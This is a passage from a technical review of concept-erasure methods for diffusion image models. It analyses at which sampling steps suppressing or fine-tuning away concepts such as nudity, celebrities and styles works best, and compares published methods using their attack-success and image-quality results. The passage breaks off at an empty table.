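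The theory based on distances between images predicts that sampling separates Snoopy from a replacement early, but separates two similar-looking people late. Snoopy has a distinctive outline and large areas of black and white in a flat drawing, so replacing him changes much of the picture. Two people of the same age, gender and colouring differ mainly in the proportions of their features.

It also predicts that smaller faces become distinguishable later. Suppose two portraits that fill the frame become distinguishable at a noise level of s = 4 in the earlier example, or about step 13 of 50. If the same faces take up a quarter of the picture's width, they cover a sixteenth of its area, and the distance between the images is four times smaller. The noise must then fall to s = 1, at about step 32, before the faces are equally distinguishable, so a single step for "identity" would not fit both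 sizes.

A celebrity's name also complicates the comparison, because it implies an age and a gender as well as a face, and often a hairstyle, clothes and a setting. These coarser features probably form before the face, so a celebrity could seem to form early in a test that replaces the name with "a person". Replacing it with the name of someone similar would give a later time.

The most extreme choice is in the experimental details for KSCU, where Zhang and colleagues train only on the last 20% of steps, from step 40 of 50, for what they call instances, such as public figures and landmarks. Their main description instead gives step 15 for everything except styles. At step 40 the signal weight is already about 0.87, and little about a face can still be undecided. If the late start works, it is probably because the changed weights also affect earlier steps, so it isn't evidence of when an identity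 forms.

A more direct test would use the prompt-switching method that Sammani and colleagues applied to other concepts. Each run would begin with a person's name and switch to a neutral description at a different step. Face recognition would be run only on the finished images, so ArcFace would not have to process blurry intermediate ones. Repeating the test with portraits and distant figures, and with similar and dissimilar replacements, would show how much of the timing depends on the identity itself rather than on the framing or the replacement.

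## Suppressing a concept at chosen steps during sampling

Measuring when a concept is active can suggest when to suppress it, but only a test can show whether suppression at those steps works. Erasers that act during sampling are well suited to such tests because they can target individual steps.

### One stretch of steps at a time

Bandara and colleagues tested this kind of suppression with a method called spectral nullification, which acts on the same cross-attention components they used in their energy measurements. The method ranks the components of all heads by how strongly they respond to the concept's name, then multiplies the output of the top 20% by a factor α. At α = 0 these components contribute nothing, and at α = 1 the network behaves as usual.

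In each test, the researchers set α to 0 for nudity during one stretch of a 30-step run and measured the attack success rate on P4D. They also measured CLIP score on 1,000 ordinary captions to see how much the suppression harmed other images. The per-step columns below divide each change by the number of steps.

| Steps suppressed | Attack success rate | Reduction per step (points) | CLIP score | CLIP score lost per step |
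|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | – | 31.54 | – |
| 0–5 | 37.9% | 6.4 | 31.47 | 0.014 |
| 5–10 | 57.6% | 2.4 | 31.41 | 0.026 |
| 10–20 | 63.2% | 0.7 | 31.24 | 0.030 |
| 20–30 | 67.4% | 0.2 | 31.12 | 0.042 |
| All 30 | 18.5% | 1.7 | 30.64 | 0.030 |

Suppression works best in the early steps. The raw success rates understate the difference because the last two stretches are twice as long as the first two. Per step, suppression in the first five steps removed about 27 times as much nudity as suppression in the last ten, and it lowered the CLIP score a third as much.

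Suppressing the concept only in the early steps is not enough, since it lets through twice as many attacks as suppressing it in all 30. Suppression in steps 0–5 alone lets through 54% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and suppression in each of the later stretches alone lets through 83%, 91% and 97%. If these effects were independent, suppression in all 30 steps would let through 39% of those attacks, for a success rate of 27%. The measured rate is 18.5%, so late suppression probably works better on images in which early suppression has already weakened the concept.

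### Suppression in proportion to energy

Full suppression at every step lowers the CLIP score the most, and suppression in a single stretch of steps leaves too much nudity. Bandara and colleagues therefore looked for a schedule that varies the strength of suppression from step to step. Let s(t) = 1 − α(t) be the strength at step t, from 0 to 1. Suppression removes some of everything the selected components add to the image, which includes both content that belongs to the concept, of size c(t), and general visual information, of size g(t).

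The researchers assume that removal adds up in proportion to s(t) and that damage grows with its square. They then minimise the damage for a fixed amount of removal R:

minimise Σ s(t)² · g(t)², subject to Σ s(t) · c(t) ≥ R

Raising s(t) slightly adds damage at the rate 2 · s(t) · g(t)² and removal at the rate c(t). In the best schedule, the ratio of these two rates is the same at every step, because otherwise moving some suppression from one step to another would achieve the same removal with less damage. Calling that common ratio λ gives

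s(t) = λ · c(t) / (2 · g(t)²)

If g(t)² is about the same at every step, the best strength is proportional to c(t), the size of the concept's part.

For example, suppose two steps have c = 4 and c = 1, g is 1 at both, and R is 2.5. Suppressing both steps at half strength removes enough of the concept and causes damage of 0.50. Using strengths of 0.59 at the first step and 0.15 at the second removes the same amount but reduces the damage to 0.37.

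Bandara and colleagues use the concept energy E(t) in place of c(t) and apply full suppression at the step where energy peaks. Judging by their energy shares for nudity, suppression is on average about half as strong in steps 5–10 as in the first five steps, about a quarter as strong in steps 10–20, and about a seventh as strong in the last ten. At each step, their full method also keeps only the components that contribute at least a tenth as much as the strongest one.

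To check that g(t)² is stable, they calculated its standard deviation over the run. It was 9.4% of the mean, averaged over the three categories of concepts, compared with 67.1% for concept energy. That supports the assumption as stated. But g(t) measures the size of a signal inside the network, which may not match the damage to the picture. In the window experiment, each step of suppression lowered the CLIP score three times as much at the end of the run as at the start. If that difference reflects the real damage, the best schedule would concentrate suppression even more heavily on the early steps.

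The squared damage term matters more, because it is the reason to spread suppression over the run. If damage grew in direct proportion to s(t), the best schedule would suppress the concept fully at the steps with the most removal per unit of damage and leave nearly all the others alone, which would be a window again. Bandara and colleagues don't test the squared form directly, but they try sharper and flatter schedules by raising the energy to a power. The exact shape seems to matter little. Squaring the energy changed the attack success rate from 10.9% to 11.1% and the CLIP score from 31.37 to 31.42, while taking the square root gave 9.9% and 31.07.

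### How much of the gain comes from timing

The energy-proportional schedule and the narrower choice of components together lowered the attack success rate on P4D to 10.9%, from 18.5% for uniform suppression. CLIP score rose from 30.64 to 31.37, close to the unedited model's 31.54. The method also beat uniform suppression in each category of the 36-concept comparison, where the remaining success rates were 25.6% for harmful content, 36.7% for objects and 41.2% for styles.

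Bandara and colleagues wanted to rule out that their method benefits simply from suppressing less, so they compared it with uniform suppression at a similar budget. They defined the budget as the number of suppressed components, weighted by strength and added up over all steps. It was 49,140 for uniform suppression and 19,068 for their method. Limiting uniform suppression to the top 8% of components reduced its budget to 19,650. This limited version let through 43.3% of attacks and had a CLIP score of 31.16.

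This control changes the number of components as well as the timing, since it drops 60% of the usual components at the early steps, where they matter most. A fairer comparison would keep all the components and suppress them at a constant 39% strength. The window experiment partly substitutes for that comparison. Suppressing the usual 20% of components for only the first five steps used a budget of about 8,200, less than half the control's, yet let through fewer attacks (37.9%). This result also supports using the budget early, although the number of components differs here too.

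Using the schedule alone, with the usual components, lowered the success rate from 18.5% to 12.8%, which doesn't fit the theory. The schedule is never stronger than uniform suppression at any step, so by the formula it should remove less of the concept. Perhaps uniform suppression also weakens the parts of a prompt that compete with nudity, such as descriptions of clothing or setting, and relaxing it lets them take effect.

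Restricting suppression to the concept's own components, at full strength and without the schedule, gave 11.7% and a CLIP score of 31.19. In the theory, this restriction reduces the damage term to zero, so there is no reason to weaken suppression at any step. Yet adding the schedule raised the CLIP score to 31.37, so suppressing the concept's own components must do some damage that the theory leaves out.

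### Filtering only the first steps

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, restrict their eraser to the early steps. They use unsafe keywords to define a "toxic" region of the text encoder's space, then measure how far leaving out each token moves the rest of the prompt away from that region. If leaving out one token moves it noticeably farther than leaving out the others, they replace that token's vector with a version that avoids the region.

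The sampler uses the filtered prompt until a certain step and then returns to the original one. The last filtered step depends on the similarity between the original prompt vectors p and their filtered version p′:

last filtered step = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p′)), rounded

The function sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0.5 at x = 0 towards 1. The formula gives 5 steps if filtering hardly changes the prompt, 7 if it turns the vectors by a right angle, and 9 at most, so the number of steps adapts to the prompt only within a narrow range. If the formula counts from the noisy start, as its wording suggests, the filter is on for at most about a fifth of a 50-step run.

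Yoon and colleagues also tried the filter without this limit, so their ablation also tests timing. On their version of P4D, the unedited model let through 98.7% of attacks. Filtering at every step lowered this to 41.7%, and filtering only the early steps lowered it to 46.1%, which is 92% of the full reduction. FID, measured here against the unedited model's images, improved slightly, from 36.5 to 36.1.

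The step limit helped more when combined with another part of the method, which damps some of the coarse patterns in the latent features. With this part running throughout sampling, FID was 42.2 and attack success was 41.0%. With the step limit, FID was 36.4 and attack success was 38.4%.

For spectral nullification, the first five of 30 steps provided only 62% of the full reduction. This difference may arise because nullification weakens the concept's contribution, whereas a filtered prompt can steer sampling towards a different picture. That picture may already be set by the time the original prompt returns, as in the prompt-switching experiments.

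### Sparing the first steps

Safe Latent Diffusion does the opposite and leaves the first steps alone. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, add a safety term to classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network makes a third noise prediction for a list of 20 unwanted subjects, S, which includes nudity, violence and drug use. The sampler then uses

ε̃ = ε(∅) + α · [ε(c) − ε(∅) − μ · (ε(S) − ε(∅))]

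where c is the user's prompt and α is again the guidance scale. The factor μ is zero wherever the prompt isn't pulling the latent towards S, so the correction affects only some of the latent's numbers.

Schramowski and colleagues delay the safety term until after a warm-up in three of their four standard settings. They argue that a strong correction at the start could greatly change an image before its main parts exist. They recommend a warm-up of 5 to 20 steps, and never more than half the run, so that the correction keeps the overall composition and alters finer details. They generated ten images for each of 4,703 prompts and used two classifiers to detect inappropriate content.

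| Setting | Warm-up (steps) | Safety scale | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1000 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2000 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5000 | 9% | 18.76 |

(The classifiers flag harmless images about as often as they flag images made with the Max setting, so the true rate there may be close to zero.)

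Settings with shorter warm-ups produce fewer inappropriate images, but they also change the safety scale and other parameters, so the table can't isolate the effect of the warm-up. In example pictures made with a fixed safety scale, a longer warm-up preserves more of the composition. The warm-up seems to improve FID only slightly, if at all. FID rises by only 0.48 from Strong to Max, even though Max removes the warm-up and more than doubles the safety scale. But FID compares whole collections of images, so it can miss changes in the composition of individual pictures.

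Bandara and colleagues' measurements suggest that warm-ups of 7, 10 and 15 steps out of 50 would miss roughly 36%, 48% and 61% of nudity's energy. The Medium and Strong settings partly make up for this with momentum, a running average of past safety terms that the sampler adds to the current one. The average builds up during the warm-up, before the sampler uses it, so an image that moves steadily towards nudity in those steps gets a stronger correction afterwards.

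A strong enough push away from a concept can evidently remove it even after the steps in which its name has the most influence. In Bandara and colleagues' comparison, Safe Latent Diffusion's Strong setting let through 11.7% of P4D attacks, almost as few as the 10.9% their own method let through. It clearly beat their method on some other sets of attacks, though with a lower CLIP score. They used 30 steps, so if they kept the standard warm-up, Safe Latent Diffusion applied no suppression for nearly the first quarter of the run.

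Yoon and colleagues got very different results with Safe Latent Diffusion. Its Strong setting let through 86.1% of P4D attacks, and its Max setting, which has no warm-up, still let through 74.2%. SAFREE let through about 38% in both papers. The two groups may have used different prompts or described the unwanted concept differently. Whatever the cause, it affected Safe Latent Diffusion's results far more than the warm-up did, so comparisons between papers are weak evidence about whether it is a mistake to leave the first steps unsuppressed.

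### Waiting until the concept is visible

*Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) checks whether an unwanted concept is forming and intervenes only if it is, because an eraser that acts on every image also changes harmless ones. It runs Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 50 steps and pauses after steps 10 and 30. At each pause, it decodes x̂₀, the sampler's current estimate of the finished image, and uses a vision-language model to check the decoded image for unwanted concepts.

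If a check detects the concept, the remaining steps use a modified cross-attention that draws on a replacement text, such as "Covered from neck to toe in clothing" for nudity. After the first check, the replacement applies only to the parts of the image that match the concept. After the second, it applies everywhere, because few steps remain and features such as painting styles cover the whole image.

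On prompts chosen to produce nudity, this reduced the share of nude images from 61.5% to 4.0%. The researchers also tried a single check at different points, using the correction that affects only matching regions.

| Steps before the only check | Images with nudity |
|---|---|
| No check | 61.5% |
| 0 | 58.0% |
| 10 | 13.5% |
| 20 | 22.5% |
| 30 | 40.0% |
| 40 | 52.5% |

A check before step 0 fails because there is nothing to detect yet. From the middle of the run onward, the checker detected nearly all the target content, so most of the nudity that remained must have been detected but not removed by the correction. Starting the correction at step 30 removed about a third of the nudity, and starting it at step 40 removed about 15%.

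The best time for a single check therefore depends on how early the checker can recognise the concept, so it is weaker evidence of when suppression works best. If a probe on the network's activations could detect nudity at step 5, correcting it from then on might work better than waiting until step 10.

Using two checks worked much better than using either alone. With only the first check, nudity still appeared in 13.5% of images. Adding the second reduced this to 4.0%, fixing about 70% of the remaining cases. Used alone, the same late check fixed only about a third of cases. Many of the images that still show nudity after the first check are probably ones where it was slow to appear or was weakened by the first correction, which should make them easier to change. Moving the first check to step 20 and keeping the second at step 30 left nudity in 8.0% of images.

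The type of correction matters as well as its timing. Meng and colleagues tested ordinary negative guidance, which pushes the image away from words such as "nude" and "naked". When they applied it from the start, 18.5% of images still showed nudity. When they applied it only after a check had found nudity, 48.5% did. They conclude that negative guidance can't remove features that have already formed, whereas their modified attention can replace them. Stronger guidance might do better, judging by Bandara and colleagues' tests of Safe Latent Diffusion with a late start.

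CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.73 to 30.81, even though checking each image should leave harmless ones untouched. The captions contained none of the unwanted concepts, so false alarms probably caused most of the drop. The vision-language model also raised the time per image from 2.8 to 8.5 seconds. Small specialised detectors reduced the time to 4.3 seconds and left nudity in 4.5% of images.

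### Learning the strength at each timestep

Bandara and colleagues calculate their schedule from measurements, but a schedule can also be learned through training. In *DuMo*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) train an added module and leave the original network frozen, so they can vary the module's strength over the run as they could with a sampling-time method. The module changes the U-Net's skip connections, which carry information from the network's shrinking part directly to its enlarging part. They chose these connections because earlier research had linked them mainly to style and detail.

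To see what the module does at different times, they divided the 1,000 timesteps into four equal groups and switched it on in some of them. When they erased Van Gogh's style, using the module in the first group mainly affected the image's structure, and using it in the second and third affected style and detail. They then divided the timesteps into 20 groups and learned a separate strength for each group at each of the 13 skip connections. Training rewarded erasing the concept and penalised changes to the model's predictions for an empty prompt.

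For Van Gogh, the learned strengths were highest in the second quarter of the timesteps. If the groups follow the order of sampling, as the first group's effect on structure suggests, this is about steps 12 to 25 of 50. Based on concept energy alone, an earlier intervention would seem better, since styles on average release over 40% of their energy in the first quarter. But the training objective also accounts for side effects, and changing the first quarter would disturb the structure. This schedule was learned for one painter, so it may not apply to other styles.

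The benefit is hard to judge from the scores. Han and colleagues measure perceptual change with LPIPS and subtract the change in images of other artists' styles from the change in images of the erased style. A higher result is meant to be better. Adding the learned strengths lowered it from 0.426 to 0.358, although example pictures kept their structure better. Any change to a Van Gogh image raises the score, including damage to its composition, so an eraser that removes the brushwork but leaves the scene intact can score lower than one that damages both. Varying the strengths only over time gave 0.318, and varying them only between layers gave 0.184.

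### Why ordinary guidance works best in the middle

Research on image quality seems to be evidence against acting early. In 2024, samplers usually kept the guidance scale constant throughout a run. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) found that guidance was harmful at high noise, useful at middle noise and mostly unnecessary at low noise. On ImageNet pictures 512 pixels wide, the best FID with constant guidance was 1.81. Using guidance at only 6 of 32 steps, all at middle to low noise, improved it to 1.40, a record at the time.

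Strong guidance at high noise pushed the images for each prompt towards a few standard compositions. Without it, the images were more varied and their colours less saturated. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose the guidance interval for SDXL by eye, and on Stable Diffusion's schedule it would cover about steps 9 to 46 of 50. They also tried switching guidance on or off at single steps, but this underestimated the harm, which seems to build up over several steps. The same could be true of suppression, which is a reason to test it over stretches of steps, as Bandara and colleagues did.

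Later work replaces the simple interval with smoother or learned schedules but mostly keeps its main lesson. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that strong early guidance reduces the overall variety of images, and recommends guidance that is weak, then strong, then weak again. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) explains this mathematically, showing that a constant scale gives much more weight to high-noise timesteps because the process adds noise far faster there. It proposes a schedule that corrects for this.

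The schedules learned in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) also apply relatively weak guidance at high noise and stronger guidance at some middle noise levels. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (2026) trains a small network to set the guidance scale. Its schedules get better human-preference and text-matching scores than constant or hand-designed ones, but each works only for the model it was trained on.

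These findings are compatible with the case for early suppression. Outside the chosen interval, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues set the guidance scale to 1, so the sampler still follows the prompt but without amplifying its effect. A prompt for nudity would therefore still influence the first steps. The two lines of research also have different goals. Strong early guidance reduces variety because it influences the image so much, and an eraser needs that influence to prevent a concept from forming. The tests in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance* fit this explanation, since guidance changed the layout most at high noise and only local details at low noise.

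Early suppression may do more damage than the window experiment suggests. Suppressing the first five steps lowered CLIP score by only 0.07, but CLIP score can stay high even if all the images have similar compositions or their compositions differ from the originals. Early guidance causes these kinds of damage, which Safe Latent Diffusion's warm-up is meant to avoid. Measuring the variety of images for each prompt, and how far harmless images move from the originals, would give a better idea of the damage.

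Limiting guidance might also give erasers more time to act. In the earlier calculation for a coarse concept, the latent committed to the concept within five steps only when guidance was strong. If a sampler left guidance off until about step 9, the latent would probably commit later to many concepts, and an eraser that skips the first steps could still suppress them. None of these papers tests that combination.

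## Fine-tuning a model on chosen steps only

Fine-tuned weights act at every sampling step, so researchers can choose only which noise levels to train on. Research groups disagree about which to choose. Li et al. and Zhang et al. train the model to erase at later steps and aim to keep its early predictions unchanged. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo et al., 2025) trains on the first half of sampling instead. Mola et al. pick a range for each concept and its replacement, and Miao et al. pick timesteps for each concept.

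On the same 50-step scale, the ranges overlap more than you would expect from the words "early" and "late". Li's eraser is called ANT.

| Method | Concept | Steps trained for erasure (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| ANT | Nudity | 7 to the end |
| ANT | Celebrities | 10 to the end |
| ANT | Styles | 3 to the end |
| KSCU | Nudity, object classes | 15 to the end |
| KSCU | Styles | 25 to the end |
| TRCE, second stage | Nudity and other harmful content | 0–25 |
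| SPARE | Celebrities | From 5–35 to 20–45, depending on the pair |

(ANT's settings appear to count down from 50, as its example pictures do.)

For nudity, ANT, KSCU and TRCE all train on steps 15 to 25. The "late" ranges also begin while the latent is mostly noise, with a signal weight of about 0.15 where ANT starts erasing nudity and 0.29 where KSCU does. ANT and KSCU both favour late erasure, but they have the widest gap in starting points, with ANT training on styles from step 3 and KSCU from step 25.

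### ANT's loss

Li and colleagues split the run at a timestep t′ and train the model differently on each side. Let ε_θ be the edited model's prediction, ε₀ the original model's, and δ the difference between the predictions with and without the concept's name c. The loss has four parts:

L = L_preserve + λ₁ · L_erase + λ₂ · L_uncond-early + λ₃ · L_uncond-late

- L_preserve = ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − [ε₀(x_t, t, ∅) + η · δ]‖², for t above t′
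- L_erase = ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − [ε₀(x_t, t, ∅) − η · δ]‖², for t below t′
- L_uncond-early = ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) − ε₀(x_t, t, ∅)‖², for t above t′
- L_uncond-late is the same expression for t below t′

L_erase is ESD's objective, limited to the later steps. L_preserve reverses the sign, so at the early steps the model learns to keep following the concept's name. The last two terms keep the unconditional prediction where it was, because changing it would affect every prompt. Each update draws one timestep from each side of t′ to balance erasure and preservation.

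A model trained this way starts to draw the unwanted concept and then steers the image away from it, as in Li and colleagues' runs with reversed guidance. For nudity, the model follows the prompt for about seven steps, although five can be enough to establish nudity in the original model's image. ANT can still succeed because it then steers away from the concept instead of only dropping the prompt.

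### The test on 100 celebrities

To find out which parts of the loss matter, Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities at once, generated portraits of them and of 100 others, and ran a celebrity detector on the results.

| Steps trained for erasure | Other parts of the loss | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| All | None | 1.9% | 77.9% |
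| All | Unconditional, all steps | 0.4% | 78.5% |
| Later | None | 3.1% | 80.9% |
| Later | Unconditional, later steps | 0.8% | 80.1% |
| Later | Early preservation | 9.1% | 85.5% |
| Later | All three | 4.3% | 88.1% |

The cleanest test of timing compares the two versions trained without the other loss terms. Training on only the later steps, rather than all of them, raised recognition of the other celebrities by about 3 points and let through about 1 point more of the erased celebrities. The full loss raised recognition of the others by about 10 points, so less than a third of that gain came from the choice of training steps, and most came from the terms that keep the model close to its original predictions.

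Those parts also weaken the erasure. With the full loss, 4.3% of the erased celebrities still appear, ten times the rate after training on all steps with the unconditional parts. Li and colleagues prefer the full loss because it scores highest on the harmonic mean of erasure and preservation, 0.917 against 0.878. Someone who cared mainly about erasure could reasonably choose the other version.

The ablation does not include the reverse case, in which the model erases at the early steps and keeps its original predictions at the later ones. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether keeping the original predictions matters especially at the early steps or would help as much at any large set of steps.

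### Spillover between steps

Li and colleagues found that training only on later steps also changed the early ones, which they had not expected. They suggest that this happens because all timesteps share the same weights. Their evidence is indirect, since the table measures finished portraits and not the early predictions.

The celebrity model's design gives a more specific reason to expect spillover. Li and colleagues built it with the framework of MACE, an existing method for erasing many concepts. MACE trains a small add-on module for each celebrity, then merges the modules into the key and value weights of the cross-attention layers. Keys and values stay the same throughout a run, so training on later steps can influence which change the model learns but can't confine the change to those steps.

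A small stray change can also do more harm at the start than at the end. In the units of the four-cluster example, where the noise has size s, each DDIM step moves the latent by the predicted noise multiplied by the change in s. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, s falls from 14.6 to 5.1 over the first ten steps and then to nearly 0 over the other forty. If spillover adds the same error to the predicted noise at every step, about 65% of the resulting displacement arises in the first ten steps, the steps ANT protects for celebrities. This calculation ignores the network's response in later steps, which would probably correct part of an early displacement or turn it into a different but natural picture.

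ANT's strength on nudity comes from selecting which weights to train, not from its timing-aware loss, even with early protection. Li and colleagues tested it on 4,703 prompts, for which the original model produced 743 exposed body parts. Fine-tuning the whole U-Net with this loss left 295, more than twice the 123 that ESD left when it edited only the layers outside cross-attention. ANT left 23 when it changed far fewer weights. To select them, the researchers calculated how strongly each weight affected the loss for many prompts and random seeds, and kept only the weights that passed a threshold every time. The selection became stable after about 100 calculations. Selecting weights from a single prompt and seed left 323 body parts, more than fine-tuning the whole U-Net did.

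The loss does seem useful with the weights held fixed. Li and colleagues replaced MACE's training loss with theirs and kept its merging procedure. Recognition of the erased celebrities stayed at 4.3%, while recognition of the others rose from 84.6% to 88.1%. For 100 artists' styles, the replacement erased more but also weakened the styles it was supposed to preserve.

### KSCU's step table

Zhang and colleagues decide in advance which step each update will use and list these steps in the Key Step Table, as follows.

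1. Choose a first step S, a last step E, a table length L and a number of repeats n.
2. Append the steps S, S + 1, and so on up to E.
3. Do this n times, then move the starting point forward by one step.
4. Continue until the table has L entries, and cut off any excess.

For nudity, S is 15 and n is 8, and training takes 700 updates. If the table has one entry per update and E is the last of the 50 steps, the first eight passes take 280 updates and the next eight take 272. The table ends about four passes later, with the starting point at step 17. The model therefore goes through nearly the same range of steps about 20 times, and the moving start makes little difference.

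The order of steps within each pass matters more to the argument, because KSCU trains on latents that the edited model produces. Suppose one update changes the prediction at step 30 and the next changes it at step 20. The sampler will then reach step 30 with a different latent, so the first update may have been wasted. Training the steps in sampling order reduces this problem, though the next pass changes the earlier steps again. Zhang and colleagues also insist on an unbroken range of steps, because they expect gaps to make the sampler jump between edited and unedited predictions. But the steps share weights, so training would change the predictions at the skipped steps too.

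At each step, the main part of the loss is ESD's target with η = 1. A second part changes the unconditional prediction, which can otherwise continue a half-formed concept after the prompt has lost its influence. Its target is

(1 + λ) · ε₀(x_t, t, ∅) − λ · ε₀(x_t, t, c), with λ = (1000 − t) · 2 × 10⁻⁵

The push away from the concept grows as sampling proceeds, but λ never exceeds 0.02, and this term has a weight of 0.0001 in the total loss. ANT, by contrast, keeps the unconditional prediction fixed. Zhang and colleagues report that erasure became clearly weaker without their adjustment, which is surprising for such a small term. During training, they also reword the prompts and add noise to the prompt vectors, which improved resistance to attacks and hardly changed FID.

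### How late can training start?

Zhang and colleagues tested different starting steps for erasing nudity on 931 prompts, for which the original model produced 575 nude regions. KSCU removed 96.5% of the regions when trained on the last 70% of steps, with an FID of 14.1. Training on all steps or on the last 80% removed about as much. Training on the last 60%, which means starting at step 20 instead of 15, removed only 79.7%, and the attack success rate rose from 47.2% to 85.3%.

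The ablation shows that KSCU can erase nudity without training on the first 30% of steps. The KSCU paper also concludes that these steps contribute little to how nudity appears, but the ablation doesn't show this, and the paper's own prompt-dropping experiment suggests otherwise.

The steep drop between steps 15 and 20 is harder to explain. The signal weight rises only from 0.29 to 0.40, and judging by Bandara and colleagues' measurements, the share of its energy that nudity's name has released rises only from about 61% to 70%. Spillover may reach only a short way back, so that training from step 15 changes the predictions at step 10 enough to matter but training from step 20 does not. Or a correction that starts at step 20 may come too late for most images, whatever happens earlier.

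Running the edited model for only part of sampling would help decide between these explanations. If nudity increased greatly when the original model ran the first 15 steps and KSCU ran the rest, that would mean KSCU's erasure had depended on its effect during those first steps, on which it was never trained. Lu and colleagues used this kind of handover to test other erasure methods and found large differences between them.

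### Does early training ruin images?

The strongest evidence against training on early steps comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained ESD on all 50 steps, on the last 70%, and on the first 70%.

| ESD trained on | Nudity removed | Attack success | FID | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 88.2% | 73.7% | 15.4 | 2,557 |
| Last 70% (15–50) | 85.9% | 80.9% | 15.2 | 2,072 |
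| First 70% (0–35) | 90.4% | 57.7% | 69.7 | 1,355 |

Zhang and colleagues blame training on the early steps for the collapse in image quality (an FID of 69.7), but that training can't be enough to cause it, because the version trained on all steps also trained on steps 0 to 15 and had an FID of 15.4. The collapsed version differs from the full one only in leaving out steps 35 to 50, which concentrates the same training on fewer steps.

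Spillover in the other direction, from early steps to late ones, could account for this. When ESD trains on all steps, the last steps have their own targets, which at low noise are close to ordinary predictions. Without those targets, nothing prevents updates made at high noise from distorting the model's fine detail. No experiment has tested this explanation, but a simple test would be to run the collapsed model with the original weights for the last 15 steps. If image quality recovered, the damage was in the late predictions.

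KSCU's early version also leaves out the last 15 steps, but it didn't collapse (its FID was 15.6), so leaving them out isn't enough to cause a collapse either. KSCU trains with a different order of steps, varied prompts and a term for the unconditional prediction, and apparently with fewer updates than ESD. Any of these could have prevented a collapse.

Restricting ESD to later steps hardly improved its images, lowering FID by 0.2, and made both removal and resistance to attacks worse. The main benefit was that training took 19% less time. The version trained on the first 70% of steps resisted attacks best, but this may be partly because its images collapsed, and broken images contain fewer recognisable bodies.

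### Steering the first half of sampling

Chen and colleagues deliberately train on early steps, after a first stage that affects every sampling step. The text encoder marks the end of each prompt, and the vector for this marker carries much of the prompt's meaning. The first stage edits the key and value weights in closed form so that the marker in a sexual prompt has the same effect as the marker in a similar prompt about clothed people.

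The second stage fine-tunes the layers that process the latent, leaving the key and value weights alone. Chen and colleagues run the original model on unsafe prompts, store the latents from the first 25 of 50 steps, and draw from them at random. At each latent, the original model supplies two strengthened predictions:

f_safe = ε₀(x_t, t, ∅) + β · [ε₀(x_t, t, c_safe) − ε₀(x_t, t, ∅)]

f_unsafe = ε₀(x_t, t, ∅) + β · [ε₀(x_t, t, c_unsafe) − ε₀(x_t, t, ∅)]

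The guidance strength β is 15. The loss compares the edited model's prediction ε_θ with both:

L_erase = max(‖ε_θ − f_safe‖² − ‖ε_θ − f_unsafe‖² + m, 0)

Expanding the squares shows what this does. The difference between the first two terms equals

2β · (midpoint − ε_θ) · [ε₀(x_t, t, c_safe) − ε₀(x_t, t, c_unsafe)]

where the midpoint lies halfway between f_safe and f_unsafe, and the product of the two vectors is a dot product. Training therefore pushes the prediction in one direction, from the unsafe concept towards the safe one. Once the prediction is closer to the safe side by the margin m, the loss is zero and the push stops.

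Chen and colleagues apply this loss to the predictions for both the unsafe prompt and the empty prompt, so the model also learns not to continue an unsafe image when it has no prompt. A preservation loss keeps the empty-prompt (unconditional) prediction unchanged on latents from unprompted runs, at all timesteps. The two losses together allow the model to treat the empty prompt differently depending on what is already in the latent, whereas ANT keeps the unconditional prediction fixed on every latent it trains on.

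The researchers measured each stage separately. The attack column below averages four sets of adversarial prompts.

| Version | Nudity on ordinary unsafe prompts | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 34.7% | 70.1% | – |
| First stage only | 5.1% | 9.8% | 11.94 |
| Second stage only | 13.9% | 36.2% | 11.03 |
| Both | 1.3% | 1.3% | 12.08 |

Used alone, the second stage lets through about half of the attacks that succeed on the unedited model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the unsafe prompt, which remains active after the early steps and can still bring sexual content into the image. When Bandara and colleagues applied suppression during the first five of 30 steps, a similar share of attacks, 54%, still succeeded, although the two methods have little else in common.

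Combining the stages blocks more attacks than their separate effects would predict. If each stage blocked attacks independently, about 5% would succeed, but only 1.3% did. The second stage also makes up for a weak first stage. With the gentlest first-stage setting, adding the second stage reduced attack success from 13.5% to 2.4% and raised FID by only 0.1.

These results are good evidence that training on early steps can be safe. When Chen and colleagues removed the preservation loss, FID rose from 12.08 to 14.64, a clear loss of quality but far less severe than ESD's collapse. They calculate FID against the unedited model's images, so their scores aren't comparable with Zhang's. Their learning rate was also ten times lower than KSCU's, which may have helped.

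Chen and colleagues chose the first half of the run because the outline of the image forms there. They didn't compare it with the second half or with the whole run, so their results are not evidence that early steps are the best ones to train on. The results do raise a doubt about KSCU's ordering argument, because random timesteps and latents from the original model were enough to train an effective second stage.

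### Choosing steps for each pair of concepts

Mola and colleagues avoid a general rule about early or late steps. Their eraser, SPARE, trains an add-on module so that the edited model's prediction for the unwanted concept c matches the original model's prediction for a replacement r:

L_forget = ‖ε₀(x_t, t, r) − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

A second loss keeps predictions for other concepts unchanged. The researchers choose the timesteps by prompt switching. The range begins at the first step where the choice of prompt affects the result and ends at the last step where switching to the replacement still has an effect.

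One experiment compared this custom range with three fixed ones in seven style replacements, training for only 50 updates each. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the erased style. On a 50-step scale, the early range covers steps 0 to 30 and the late range covers steps 20 to 50.

| Replacement | Late | Early | All steps | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
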